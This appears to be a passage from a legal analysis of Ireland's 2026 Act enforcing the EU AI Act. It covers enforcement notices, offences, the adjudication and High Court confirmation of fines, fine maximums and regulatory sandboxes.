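If a company ignores a prohibition notice, the inspector must take whatever steps they consider necessary to enforce it, which can include seizing and destroying the product. The authority can also ask the High Court for an order forbidding the company's conduct, which is far riskier to defy than an inspector. Section 71 provides no such order for contravention notices, so the authority would have to prosecute the company or, as most authorities can, seek an administrative fine.

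Head 57 would have let authorities ask the High Court to order immediate compliance with either kind of notice. The court would have had to grant the order unless the company had acted honestly, cooperated reasonably and had some other good reason to avoid it. Head 57 would also have required authorities to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, send the company their preliminary findings and normally allow it 14 days to reply before taking enforcement measures.

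Head 57 needed rewriting because it contradicted itself. Its first paragraph let an authority apply to the court without telling the company, while a later one required the authority to tell the company except in urgent cases. But the Act left out the whole head, so regulators lost a useful remedy for ignored contravention notices and companies lost a clear right to reply before enforcement.

### Can an inspector seize software?

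The Act's definition of an AI product covers software, including updates, plug-ins and cloud services, so inspectors can use all these measures against software. Some of them, such as recall and withdrawal, work well. Under the EU AI Act, a recall can mean disabling a system for the organisations that use it, and a withdrawal means stopping further supply. A company that sells CV-screening software online could do both in an afternoon by closing its customers' accounts and taking down its sales page.

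An inspector can seize software that runs on a single machine, such as a hospital scanner, by taking the machine. Seizure is harder if the software runs in the cloud, because the servers may be abroad, or may belong to another company and hold the data of unrelated customers. Copying the software would preserve evidence but wouldn't stop anyone from using the original. For most online services, a prohibition notice will therefore be more useful than a seizure.

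It is also unclear what an inspector would have to destroy. Deleting the software from customers' computers achieves little if the provider can reinstall it the next day. The Act's definition of a product includes its components, which could include the trained model, and that may have cost millions of euro to develop. If the provider built its product on another company's general-purpose model, it could delete its own software but not that model. In either case, an inspector would find it very hard to prove that no backup remained.

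Section 73 normally delays destruction until the time for an appeal has passed or a court has decided the appeal. This protection is important because deleting every copy of a model would be irreversible. The choice of court depends on the product's estimated value, but if one licence costs €3,000 and the model behind it cost €3 million, it isn't obvious which figure counts. The section also lets inspectors dispose of a product by returning it to its developer, which is pointless for software because the developer already has the original.

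### What counts as a crime?

The offences under the Irish law are about how people deal with inspectors, notices and adjudicators, and how they handle confidential information. Breaking the EU AI Act is not in itself one of them. The table shows the main offences. A class A fine is at most €5,000.

| Offence | Maximum on summary conviction (without a jury) | Maximum on indictment (normally with a jury) |
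|---|---|---|
| Obstructing an inspector or refusing a request; ignoring a notice to remove content; giving an adjudicator false information; leaking confidential information | Class A fine and 12 months in prison | €250,000 and five years |
| Breaking the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act; disobeying an adjudicator's direction | Class A fine and six months | €50,000 and five years |
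| Refusing access to data or source code under section 58; ignoring a contravention or prohibition notice | Class A fine and six months | Not available |

The maximum penalties do not always match the seriousness of the conduct. Refusing to give an inspector a password could lead to five years in prison, but continuing to sell a banned product despite a prohibition notice carries six months at most. A €5,000 fine would not deter a large company, so regulators will have to rely on seizures, court orders and administrative fines to make it obey.

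Section 70 also prohibits knowingly giving an inspector false information, but the subsection that creates the section's offences does not include this. A prosecutor might argue that lying to an inspector is a form of obstruction. Otherwise, the remedy is the administrative fine that the EU AI Act provides for misleading the authorities. Lying to an adjudicator, however, is clearly a crime.

Under section 122, defendants have a defence if they show that they made all reasonable efforts to comply. This might protect a deployer that received a contravention notice and repeatedly asked its supplier for a correction, but it would not protect one that never opened the notice.

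Directors, managers and other officers can be guilty along with their company if they approved the offence, went along with it or allowed it through wilful neglect. If a director told staff to lock inspectors out of the computer system, a court could imprison the director as well as fine the company.

A market surveillance authority can bring the less serious prosecutions itself, within 12 months of the alleged offence. If it wins, the court will normally order the defendant to pay for the investigation as well as the trial. The bill for expert testing of an AI system could easily exceed the €5,000 fine.

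## How does a suspected infringement become a fine?

No Irish regulator can fine a company under the EU AI Act on its own authority. Usually, an inspector builds the case, an independent adjudicator decides whether the company broke the rules and how much it should pay, and the company owes nothing until the High Court confirms the decision. Even an uncontested case is likely to take almost four months to get from the first formal notice to the court.

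Part 6 of the 2026 Act gives this procedure to 11 regulators, although two cannot use it yet. The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) have their own procedures.

### A case from January to May

Suppose inspectors from the Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) have visited the employer in Cork who uses software to read moods from video calls. They have copied the software's logs and think the employer should be fined. The table shows how the case would run if everyone acted quickly and the employer did not appeal. The dates are imaginary, and working days exclude weekends and public holidays.

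| Date in 2027 | Step | Time limit in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | An inspector serves a notice of suspected non-compliance (section 79) | None |
| 25 January | The employer replies | The inspector chooses the deadline |
| 26 January | The inspector refers the case to the AI Office, which assigns an adjudicator (section 83) | As soon as practicable for the assignment |
| 27 January | The adjudicator invites written submissions (section 88) | 30 working days, which end on 10 March |
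| 11 March | The adjudicator finds an infringement and invites submissions on the fine (sections 99 and 105) | The adjudicator chooses the deadline |
| 19 March | The adjudicator sets the fine and sends the WRC a written record (sections 100 and 101) | As soon as practicable for the record |
| 22 March | The WRC adopts the finding and notifies the employer (section 102) | 14 working days to adopt or decline |
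| End of April | The time for an appeal runs out (section 107) | 28 working days |
| 4 May | The WRC asks the High Court to confirm the finding (section 110) | As soon as practicable |

The notice of suspected non-compliance starts the process that can lead to a fine, but it does not order the employer to do anything. To stop the software, the inspector would have to serve a prohibition notice as well. If new evidence turns up, the inspector can send a supplemental notice, and the employer gets another chance to reply. If the inspector no longer suspects non-compliance, the inspector must write to the employer, and the notice lapses.

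Section 81 lets the WRC publish the notice on its website, without personal data. A company's name is not normally personal data, so the WRC could publicly name the suspected company in January, two months before any ruling, and the publicity could harm a small firm more than the fine.

The inspector needs the WRC's consent to refer the case. The WRC then gives the adjudicator and the employer the evidence, any earlier notices, a summary of the employer's arguments and the inspector's view of how well the employer cooperated. The WRC can withdraw the case at any time before the adjudicator makes a finding.

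An adjudicator can direct either side to answer questions or produce records, and can ask outsiders for information. The company that supplied the mood-reading software, for example, might get such a request and would have to answer at its own expense, but section 90 contains no penalty for ignoring it. An oral hearing is a stronger option because refusing a summons to one is a crime. The adjudicator can hold a hearing only after issuing a direction to one of the parties, and only if he or she cannot settle a dispute of fact any other way. If the manager swore that nobody had ever switched on the mood feature and an employee swore that someone had, the adjudicator could hear both of them under cross-examination.

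The adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities, so an infringement only has to be more likely than not. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Act is unclear about whether a finding of infringement must lead to a fine. Section 100 requires the adjudicator to set an amount after any such finding, but section 101 refers to the fine "if any".

The WRC's choice at this stage can only help the employer. The WRC can decline to adopt the finding only if it is not satisfied that an infringement took place. It cannot change the fine, or appeal if it thinks the amount too low. If the adjudicator clears the employer, the WRC has to accept that. (The subsection on this point refers to section 100, on fines, but the reference must be to section 99.)

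Section 104 forbids the employer to tell anyone about the WRC's notice of its decision, or even that the notice exists, unless the WRC agrees or has published the adjudicator's record. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The section has no exception for talking to a lawyer. A court would surely read one in, since the employer has to decide within 28 working days whether to appeal.

### Where can the case slow down?

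The 30 working days for submissions and the 28 for an appeal add up to about 12 weeks. The adjudicator might move sooner if the employer replied early, but nothing shortens the appeal period. Even if the employer admitted everything, the WRC would have to wait the full 28 days before going to court. Section 113 requires the WRC to ask for the employer's written consent to the confirmation, but consent only simplifies the court papers.

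Most other steps, including the investigation before the first notice and the adjudicator's decision, have no deadline. The adjudicator can also extend the time for submissions without limit, whereas the Scheme allowed at most 15 extra days. The Scheme required the High Court to act as quickly as justice allowed in both appeals and confirmations. The Act keeps that requirement only for appeals.

A question of law could cause the longest delay. Suppose the software scores boredom, and the two sides disagree about whether boredom is an emotion. The adjudicator can refer the question to the High Court under section 92, and cannot make a finding on the matter until the court answers. The High Court could then ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what the ban means, which would probably add more than a year.

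Delay can also affect employees. Under section 97, an employee who obtained the inspector's papers from the case could not normally use them to sue the employer until the High Court had confirmed the finding.

### What can the High Court change?

The High Court examines a case much more closely if the company appeals. It can annul all or part of the finding for a serious and significant error of law or fact, for several minor errors that add up to a serious one, or for unfair procedure. It can then send the case back to the same or a different adjudicator, or substitute its own decision. The company must present all its grounds and evidence at the start, and needs the court's permission to add more later.

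If the company does not appeal, the court must accept the adjudicator's findings of fact. It must also confirm the result unless the record shows a legal error so basic that it leaves the finding without any basis, or the fine is clearly excessive. If there is such an error, the court sends the case back to an adjudicator. If only the fine is wrong, the court can reduce it but not increase it. Section 108 contains no such restriction for appeals, so a company that appeals may risk a higher fine.

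Suppose the adjudicator based the employer's fine on 200 monitored employees, when the logs show 20. On appeal, this could well count as a serious error of fact. Without an appeal, the judge would have to treat the figure of 200 as true, even with the logs in the court file. But if the record showed that the adjudicator had refused to consider the ban's exception for medical and safety uses, the judge could send the case back without an appeal, because the mistake would be plain from the record itself.

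A company that misses the appeal deadline can get more time only if there are exceptional reasons outside its control and the court has not yet dealt with the confirmation. A company that loses its appeal can go to the Court of Appeal only if the High Court certifies that the case raises a point of law of exceptional public importance and that a further appeal is in the public interest.

Once the High Court has confirmed a fine, the regulator can collect it like any other court debt. The Act is less clear about when a fine upheld on appeal takes effect. Under section 114, a fine takes effect when it is confirmed under section 111, but section 111 is designed for cases without an appeal. The gap should not matter much, because the High Court can set a payment date when it upholds a fine, and the company would then be bound by a court order.

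### Who are the adjudicators?

The AI Office nominates adjudicators using criteria prescribed by the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, who then appoints them. The Minister can refuse a nominee only if the nominee fails to meet the criteria or lacks independence. Inspectors cannot serve as adjudicators. An adjudicator who cannot be independent in a case must withdraw from it.

The Office takes adjudicators in turn from its numbered list, so nobody can steer a case to a lenient adjudicator, but nobody can choose an expert either. A specialist in employment law could get a case about software that looks for tumours in scans. The Scheme would have made it easier to combine legal and technical knowledge by letting several adjudicators sit together and giving them assistants, but the Act provides for neither.

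Only the government as a whole can remove an adjudicator, on grounds such as serious misconduct or three months of unexplained inactivity. The rules on length of appointment protect adjudicators less. The Minister sets each term, and the Act has no minimum term and no rule about renewal, so an adjudicator who hoped for a second term might be reluctant to displease the Minister. Head 77 of the Scheme would have made terms either non-renewable or renewable on independently assessed criteria.

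The regulator that brings a case pays the adjudicator a daily rate, which is the same for every adjudicator, so it cannot reward a friendly one with higher pay. But under section 119 the adjudicator is paid for every working day from the assignment to the delivery of the finding, whether or not they work on the case that day, and so earns more from a slow case than a quick one. In the Cork case, the adjudicator would be paid for 37 days, including 30 spent waiting for submissions. A small regulator may also hesitate to bring a case because of the cost, particularly since the fine goes to the Exchequer and not to the regulator.

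### Why does Irish law separate these roles?

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's notes to the Scheme trace almost every step to the Communications Regulation and Digital Hub Development Agency (Amendment) Act 2023, which set up a similar system for telecoms. The Competition (Amendment) Act 2022 had already taken the same approach in competition law. It allows adjudication officers to fine companies for price-fixing and other breaches without a criminal trial, but the High Court must confirm the fines.

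The Irish Constitution explains much of this caution. Article 34 reserves the administration of justice to judges in courts. Article 37 lets other people exercise "limited functions and powers of a judicial nature" in matters that are not criminal. An official who finds that a company broke the law and orders it to pay millions is doing something very like a judge's work, so a law that allows this must stay within Article 37 or leave the decisive step to a court.

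In a case about the Solicitors Act 1954, the Supreme Court held that a Law Society committee could not have the power to strike solicitors off, because a power with such serious consequences was not "limited". A company facing a very large fine could argue that the power to impose it is not limited either.

The most important recent judgment, *Zalewski* (2021), concerned the WRC. Tomasz Zalewski, who had lost his job in a shop, challenged the system in which WRC adjudication officers decide claims such as unfair dismissal. A majority of the Supreme Court held that these officers do administer justice, but that Article 37 permits it. The court still faulted the law for requiring every hearing to be private and for making no provision for evidence on oath. Under the first schedule of the 2026 Act, by contrast, adjudicators normally hold hearings in public and can take sworn evidence.

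High Court confirmation further protects Part 6 from constitutional challenge, but may not fully settle the question. In *Zalewski*, a worker needed a District Court order to enforce a WRC award, and the majority did not think this took the WRC's work outside Article 34. A company could argue that a High Court judge who has to accept the facts, and normally has to confirm the fine, is not making the decision either. The State could answer that any company can get a fuller review by appealing. That answer and the adjudicators' independence are probably enough to defend Part 6, but the question will remain open until a court rules on it.

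### Is the procedure too slow?

An inspector who has spent months on a case may find it hard to see the other side. Under Part 6, the employer in Cork can give its side to the inspector, to the adjudicator, and again before the adjudicator sets the fine. Careful procedure can also help regulators, because large companies are likely to challenge large fines, and a fine is easier to defend in court if the body that brought the case did not also decide it.

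The drawback is that punishment comes late. Inspectors' notices can stop the harm in the meantime, so the delay matters more for deterrence than for the safety of people a dangerous system could hurt. A company that has already made its money from a banned system has a strong incentive to prolong the case, and each extra step gives it another opportunity to do so.

The Scheme had the same basic structure. Head 89 made every penalty depend on High Court confirmation, and section 114 of the Act repeats it almost word for word. But the Scheme had ways to finish a case early, which the Act leaves out.

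| | The Scheme | The 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with an agreed penalty | Yes (Head 65) | No procedure |
| Binding commitments by the company | Yes (Head 64) | No procedure |
| What the adjudicator can impose | A fine, an order to stop or remedy the breach, or both (Head 88) | A fine |
| Oral hearing on disputed facts | The company could insist on one (Head 82) | The adjudicator decides |
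| Regulator's role after a finding of infringement | To notify the company within 7 days (Head 90) | To adopt or decline the finding within 14 working days |
| Time to appeal | 28 days (Head 98) | 28 working days |

Under Head 65, the employer and the inspector could have agreed on a fine, which an adjudicator would then have imposed by consent. Under Head 64, the employer could have made a binding commitment to remove the software and delete the mood scores. The WRC would have had to pause the case while the employer kept to the commitment, and would normally have published the commitment.

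Informal deals are still possible under the Act, because an inspector does not have to refer a case and a regulator can withdraw one. But an informal promise is not binding, and the public may never hear of it. Losing the adjudicator's power to order a company to stop a breach matters less. Under Head 89, such an order would also have had to wait for the High Court, so an inspector's notice is quicker.

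High Court confirmation is therefore easier to defend than the lack of a settlement procedure. Confirmation may be constitutionally necessary, and should take little of a judge's time in an uncontested case. Without settlements, a company that admits its breach and wants to pay the fine has to go through much the same procedure as one that denies the breach.

### The Central Bank and the CCPC

Part 6 does not apply to the Central Bank, which uses its existing sanctions procedure under the Central Bank Act 1942. Section 133 lets it impose fines under the EU AI Act after an inquiry, or under the 1942 Act's provisions for firms that admit a breach or settle. A bank whose credit-scoring model broke the rules could therefore settle, while a phone company with a similar model could not. The Central Bank can add its ordinary sanctions, such as a reprimand. Its sanctions need High Court confirmation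 too.

Part 9 of the Act adds a new procedure to the Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2014, although the Department's explanatory memorandum to the Bill describes the CCPC as using its "existing adjudicative or enforcement machinery". A CCPC inspector investigates, sends the company a draft report and allows it 28 days to comment. The final report must not express a view on whether the company should pay a fine. An odd number of CCPC members, at least three, then decide on the infringement and the fine. A member who ordered the investigation cannot take part.

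The company has 28 days to appeal. Appeals go to the Circuit Court if the fine is €75,000 or less and to the High Court if it is more. If the company does not appeal, the Circuit Court must confirm the decision, however large the fine. The CCPC's own members make the decision that Part 6 gives to an outsider. This is odd, because the CCPC's competition cases go to adjudication officers who must by law be independent.

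The list of infringements that the CCPC can punish also differs from the general one because it omits Article 5, which contains the bans. If a talking toy used AI to pressure children into dangerous stunts, the CCPC's inspectors could seize the toys and serve a prohibition notice, but the CCPC could not fine the manufacturer for breaching the ban. The omission may be deliberate, because the Scheme did not give the CCPC any part of Article 5 to enforce. But Part 9 sets a maximum fine for breaches of Article 5, and that maximum would never apply if the omission is deliberate.

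The CCPC's list is longer in another respect, because it includes Article 73, on reporting serious incidents. Once the high-risk duties start, the CCPC will be able to fine a toy manufacturer that fails to report a child's injury, but the Health Products Regulatory Authority will have no equivalent power under Part 6 over a company that hides a fault in its tumour-detection software.

According to the Department's note to Head 59, the WRC, the Data Protection Commission, Coimisiún na Meán and the Commission for Communications Regulation also gave a preliminary view that keeping their own procedures might be more efficient. All four are nevertheless on the list for Part 6.

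### Can the Minister seek a fine?

The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment and the Minister for Transport are among the 15 designated authorities but not the 11 in section 78, which lists only market surveillance authorities. Both ministers are notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that assess products. Neither can appoint inspectors under the Act or send a case to an adjudicator.

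An organisation approved to assess AI can also be fined under Article 99 of the EU AI Act if it breaks its own duties. Suppose an Irish laboratory assessed AI in lifts for its parent company, breaking its duty to be independent of the companies it assesses. The Minister could withdraw the laboratory's approval but could not seek a fine. An inspector from the Health and Safety Authority, which regulates lifts, could probably start the case, because section 79 covers these infringements and does not reserve them for any particular regulator.

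Keeping the Minister out of Part 6 makes sense. The Minister appoints the adjudicators and prescribes their pay, so a company would have grounds to complain if the Minister could also bring cases before them.

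## How large can a fine be?

The largest fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies only to breaches of the bans in Article 5. Small companies face much lower maximums, and the limit for an Irish public body is €1 million. No authority in the EU appears to have imposed a fine under the Act by early December 2026.

### The three maximums

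Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets a maximum for each of three kinds of infringement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording:

- **Prohibited practices (Article 5):** €35 million or 7% of turnover
- **Other listed duties:** €15 million or 3%. The list covers most duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers, the transparency rules in Article 50, and the duties of notified bodies.
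- **Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information** given to an authority or notified body that asked for it: €7.5 million or 1%

The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower figure for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The European Commission can also fine providers of general-purpose AI models under a separate article.

A provider that trains a high-risk system on poor data risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover, not 7%. The table of fines by Lynch and Davis mistakenly applies the highest maximum to breaches of "requirements on data". The Commission's 2021 proposal put data requirements in the top category, but the final Act did not.

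The rule on misleading information in section 105 of the 2026 Act covers answers to inspectors and replies to a notice of suspected non-compliance, and it applies even without an intention to deceive. If the employer in Cork that reads moods from video calls left some logs out of its reply by mistake, it could be fined for the omission as well as for using the software.

The table shows the maximums for four imaginary companies and a public body.

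| Who broke the rules | Prohibited practice | Other listed duty | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with €2 billion turnover | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |
| Company with €100 million turnover and 1,000 staff | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Company with €100 million turnover and 400 staff | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Small company with €8 million turnover | €560,000 | €240,000 | €80,000 |
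| Irish public body | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |

For a large company, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million for prohibited practices and other listed duties, or €750 million for misleading information. Below those thresholds, the fixed sum is the limit, and it can be a large share of turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 million, 7% is only €7 million, so the limit for prohibited practices is €35 million, more than a third of its turnover.

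The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission's fines for failing to report serious incidents have no stated maximum. The new section 46K of the Competition and Consumer Protection Act 2014 takes its maximums from Article 99, which does not list that duty. Any fine would still have to be proportionate.

### Does the lower limit cover medium-sized companies that grow?

An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, a company that grew too large to meet this definition moved straight to the higher limits. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice would rise from €3.5 million to €35 million.

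The Digital Omnibus on AI softened this jump by adding Article 99(6a), which extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps". These are companies that are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The company with 400 staff in the table is one of them.

The new paragraph does not apply to prohibited practices, for which small mid-caps still face the full €35 million. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers wanted to ease the transition for growing companies while keeping the Act's level of protection. Excluding prohibited practices is reasonable because a growing company may struggle with technical documentation but can more easily avoid a banned practice.

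The 2026 Act does not mention the change. Section 105, in the text published by the Houses of the Oireachtas, applies the lower limit only to companies "referred to in Article 99(6)", which means SMEs. The provisions for the Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission omit the change too. A small mid-cap could rely on the EU rule directly and would probably succeed, but the legislation promised for autumn 2026 would be a good opportunity to correct the Irish text.

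### Whose turnover counts?

Suppose the employer in Cork has 200 staff and a turnover of €30 million. If it is independent, it counts as an SME, and its maximum fine for reading moods is €2.1 million. If it belongs to a multinational group with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is probably €140 million.

The percentages in Article 99 apply to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that the EU AI Act does not define. In EU competition law, an undertaking can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied that meaning to data protection fines and held that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. A company could argue that the AI Act is different, because the preamble to the data protection law refers to competition law and the AI Act's does not. But the two laws' wording on fines is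 so similar that the argument would probably fail.

Group membership also affects whether a company counts as an SME, because the definition normally includes the staff and turnover of companies under the same control. A multinational cannot get the lower limit by putting its AI business into a small subsidiary.

Article 99 uses turnover for the "preceding financial year" but does not specify whether that means the year before the infringement or the year before the decision. Competition law uses the year before the decision. The difference could be large for AI companies, which often grow quickly. If a company's turnover rose from €1 billion in the year before the infringement to €3 billion in the year before the decision, its maximum fine for a prohibited practice would be €70 million based on the earlier year and €210 million based on the later one.

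### How does an adjudicator choose the amount?

The adjudicator has no tariff or formula for setting a fine. Section 105 requires the fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and refers the adjudicator to the ten factors in Article 99(7). The table applies these factors to the employer in Cork.

| Factor | What the adjudicator might ask |
|---|---|
| Nature, gravity, duration and consequences | Did the software monitor 20 employees or 200, and for how long? |
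| Fines by other market surveillance authorities for the same infringement | Has another regulator already fined the employer for using the software? |
| Fines under other laws for the same conduct | Has the Data Protection Commission fined the employer for collecting the scores? |
| Size, turnover and market share | Is this a small firm or part of a multinational? |
| Other aggravating or mitigating factors, including financial gain | Did the employer save money by using the software? |
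| Cooperation with the authorities | Did it switch the software off when inspectors raised the problem? |
| Responsibility, given the precautions it took | Did anyone check the software against the bans before buying it? |
| How the authority found out | Did the employer report itself? |
| Intention or negligence | Did managers know about the ban? |
| Action to reduce the harm | Did the employer delete the scores and review decisions based on them? |

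A previous fine for the same conduct may lower a new fine but does not rule one out. Article 99 also has no equivalent of the data protection rule that limits the total fine when linked activities break several provisions. An adjudicator could therefore fine the employer separately for the software and for a misleading reply, as long as the total was proportionate.

The list does not include repeat offending, although Article 100, on fines for EU institutions, does. An adjudicator can still treat it as an aggravating factor and, under section 99 of the 2026 Act, may consider earlier decisions that the High Court has confirmed.

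Article 99(7) applies to the decision "whether to impose" a fine as well as to its amount. The 2026 Act is unclear on whether an adjudicator can find an infringement without imposing a fine, but Article 99(7) supports the reading that they can.

The factors have no weights, so two adjudicators could reach very different amounts on the same facts. Adjudicators must consider any relevant European Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act, but Article 96, which lists the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines, does not include the calculation of fines. Later adjudicators and companies will therefore have little to compare a fine with except the first few Irish decisions.

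### Should public bodies pay less?

Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined. Ireland capped these fines at €1 million for every kind of infringement. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and €750,000 for other breaches. Ireland may have taken its limit from its data protection law, which already capped most fines on public bodies at €1 million.

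The best argument for limiting fines on public bodies is that taxpayers would bear the cost. Fines go to the Exchequer, which also funds much of the public sector, so a €50 million fine on the health service would either take money from patient care or come back to the service as extra funding. Public bodies also have no shareholders to press managers. An order to stop using a system may do more good than a fine, and the limit does not affect inspectors' power to issue such an order.

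The argument against the limit is that public bodies make some of the decisions in which AI can do the most harm, such as who gets a welfare payment, and people usually cannot go to another provider. The Health Service Executive spends more than €20 billion a year, so a €1 million fine would equal less than half an hour of its spending. The limit also means that a private hospital group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for breaking its duties as a deployer, while a public hospital that did the same thing could be fined at most €1 million.

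Limiting fines on public bodies is sensible, but a single maximum is crude. A public body faces the same maximum for using a banned system as for giving an inspector incomplete information. The limit also gives small public bodies little protection. An agency with a budget of €2 million could be fined half of it, while a private company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. A limit based on each body's budget, with a higher percentage for prohibited practices, would have avoided both problems.

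### Will Ireland collect the money?

Ireland's record with data protection fines suggests that collecting a very large fine could take years. Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission has imposed some of the largest fines in the EU. Eleven fines on WhatsApp, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn between 2021 and May 2025 come to just over €4 billion. They include €225 million for WhatsApp in 2021, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023 and €530 million for TikTok in May 2025. By the start of 2026, the State had collected very little of the total, probably less than 1%.

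Fines go unpaid mainly because companies do not have to pay while they appeal. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a fine takes effect only when a court has confirmed it, and large companies have appealed against most of the large fines. Some disputes also go through the EU courts. WhatsApp, for example, separately challenged a decision by a European board of data protection regulators that required the Irish regulator to increase its proposed fine. The unpaid fines are therefore mostly disputed sums, not evidence that companies are ignoring final court orders.

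Fines under the 2026 Act could run into the same problem, because they also need a court's confirmation. The delays may be shorter, because no European board sets the amount of an AI fine imposed in Ireland, which removes one source of litigation, and the High Court can overturn a decision only on limited grounds. But much of the new EU AI Act's wording is untested, so the first large cases will probably raise questions for the Court of Justice.

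A company can benefit from delaying payment of a fine even if it eventually loses its appeal. The sections of the 2026 Act on fines and appeals do not provide for interest while an appeal is under way. A company that kept €140 million for four years and earned 3% a year on it would make about €17 million, which could easily pay for the appeal. Charging interest from the date of the adjudicator's decision would remove much of the incentive to delay without limiting the right to appeal.

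### Has anyone been fined yet?

There is no sign that any member state had imposed a fine under the EU AI Act by early December 2026. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described a first test of the rules, 20 months after the original bans took effect. An Irish fine by then was very unlikely because the procedure was new.

The new ban on nudification apps may produce an early case. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, when the ban took effect, the European Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms. Such questioning can end without a fine, and the apps' makers may be small enough to qualify for the lower limit. An SME with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, so an order to take its app off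 the market would probably hurt it more.

Each member state must report its fines and any related court cases to the Commission every year. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must review how states have used their penalties, only eight months after the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin.

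## How can AI systems be tested or used before full approval?

Irish law provides three ways to test or use an AI system before it has passed the checks that normally come before sale. A developer can join a regulatory sandbox, where officials supervise its work. A developer can also test a high-risk system on real people, normally for up to six months. In an emergency, a regulator can allow the use of a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is finished.

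AI systems can be tested in a laboratory without permission because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

| | Regulatory sandbox | Real-world testing | Temporary authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of the 2026 Act | 46 and 47 | 48 to 50 | 55 and 56 |
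| Who decides | The AI Office of Ireland | A market surveillance authority | A market surveillance authority |
| Time limit | Set in the sandbox plan | Six months, extendable once | Until the conformity assessment is complete |
| Protection from fines | Yes, with conditions | No | No |

### What happens in a sandbox?

Suppose a 12-person start-up in Galway has written software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The software works well on invented patients, but nobody has tried it on real ones.

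The AI Office of Ireland would decide whether to admit the start-up. Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, sandboxes must be open to any current or future provider that meets the selection criteria, and applicants must get an answer within three months. The start-up and the authorities would then agree on a sandbox plan with appropriate safeguards. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, this plan must include any real-world testing plan, so the start-up would not have to negotiate a separate one.

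Supervision is meant to be more like coaching than inspection. *Article 57*, an online copy of the original provision, requires the authorities to give guidance and support in identifying risks, and to check whether the measures against them work. For example, they might ask the start-up to compare how its software ranks men and women with chest pain. If they found a serious risk that nobody could reduce, they could suspend or end the project.

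At the end, the start-up would get a report on what it did and learned. Regulators and notified bodies must take the report into account in the start-up's favour, which should speed up the conformity assessment. But the start-up would still have to complete the assessment before selling a system subject to the high-risk duties.

### Can a participant be fined?

Under Article 57(12) of the EU AI Act, the authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the Act in the sandbox if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authorities' guidance in good faith. The protection can extend to another law, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the participant and gave guidance on complying with it. For example, if the Data Protection Commission had helped supervise the start-up and advised it on patient records, the start-up would also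 be protected from a data protection fine over that work.

The protection covers only fines. A patient whom the software harmed could still sue, and inspectors would keep their power to order changes.

Ireland's sandbox arrangement has a flaw. Article 57 requires a country's "competent authorities" to establish the sandbox, and participants are protected from fines only if they follow a competent authority's guidance. The AI Office of Ireland appears not to be one, because the Bill dropped the Office's market surveillance role. The drafters may have overlooked this change, since section 46 refers to guidelines for "other relevant competent authorities", as if the Office were one. An adjudicator would probably still honour the protection, because the State could hardly fine a company for following the State's own advice. Until the government corrects the Office's status, a cautious participant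 should also ask a regulator such as the Health Products Regulatory Authority to sign its plan.

### Reusing old patient records

The start-up wants to train its software on a hospital's past emergency records, which the hospital collected to treat patients. Data protection law normally restricts reusing such records for a new purpose. Section 47 allows this reuse within a sandbox, under the conditions in Article 59 of the EU AI Act.

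The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of the listed areas, which include public health, transport safety and the quality of public services. The triage software should qualify, but a company that makes CV-screening software for private employers would struggle to. The main conditions for using the data are:

- Anonymous or artificial data would not be good enough for meeting the high-risk requirements.
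- The developer keeps the data in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter.
- The work does not lead to decisions that affect the people in the records.
- Nobody shares personal data created in the sandbox outside it.
- The developer deletes the personal data when its participation ends or the retention period expires.
- The authorities publish a short summary of the project online.

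Article 59 does not itself require the patients' consent, but the rest of data protection law still applies. Section 47 does not oblige the hospital to share its records, so the start-up would have to persuade it to do so.

Head 35 of the Scheme would have had the Data Protection Commission supervise any sandbox that processed personal data. Under the Act, the Office must involve the Commission in supervising such a sandbox, but only on the aspects relevant to data protection, which suits the Commission's expertise better.

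### Do small firms still get priority?

The Act changed who makes the sandbox rules. Under Head 35 of the General Scheme, the AI Office of Ireland could have set the conditions for participation and issued guidelines. Under section 46 of the Act, the Minister may make regulations on these matters after consulting the other ministers concerned. Regulations are easier to enforce than guidelines, and either house of the Oireachtas can annul them, but they are slower to change if the first participants' experience shows that a rule works badly.

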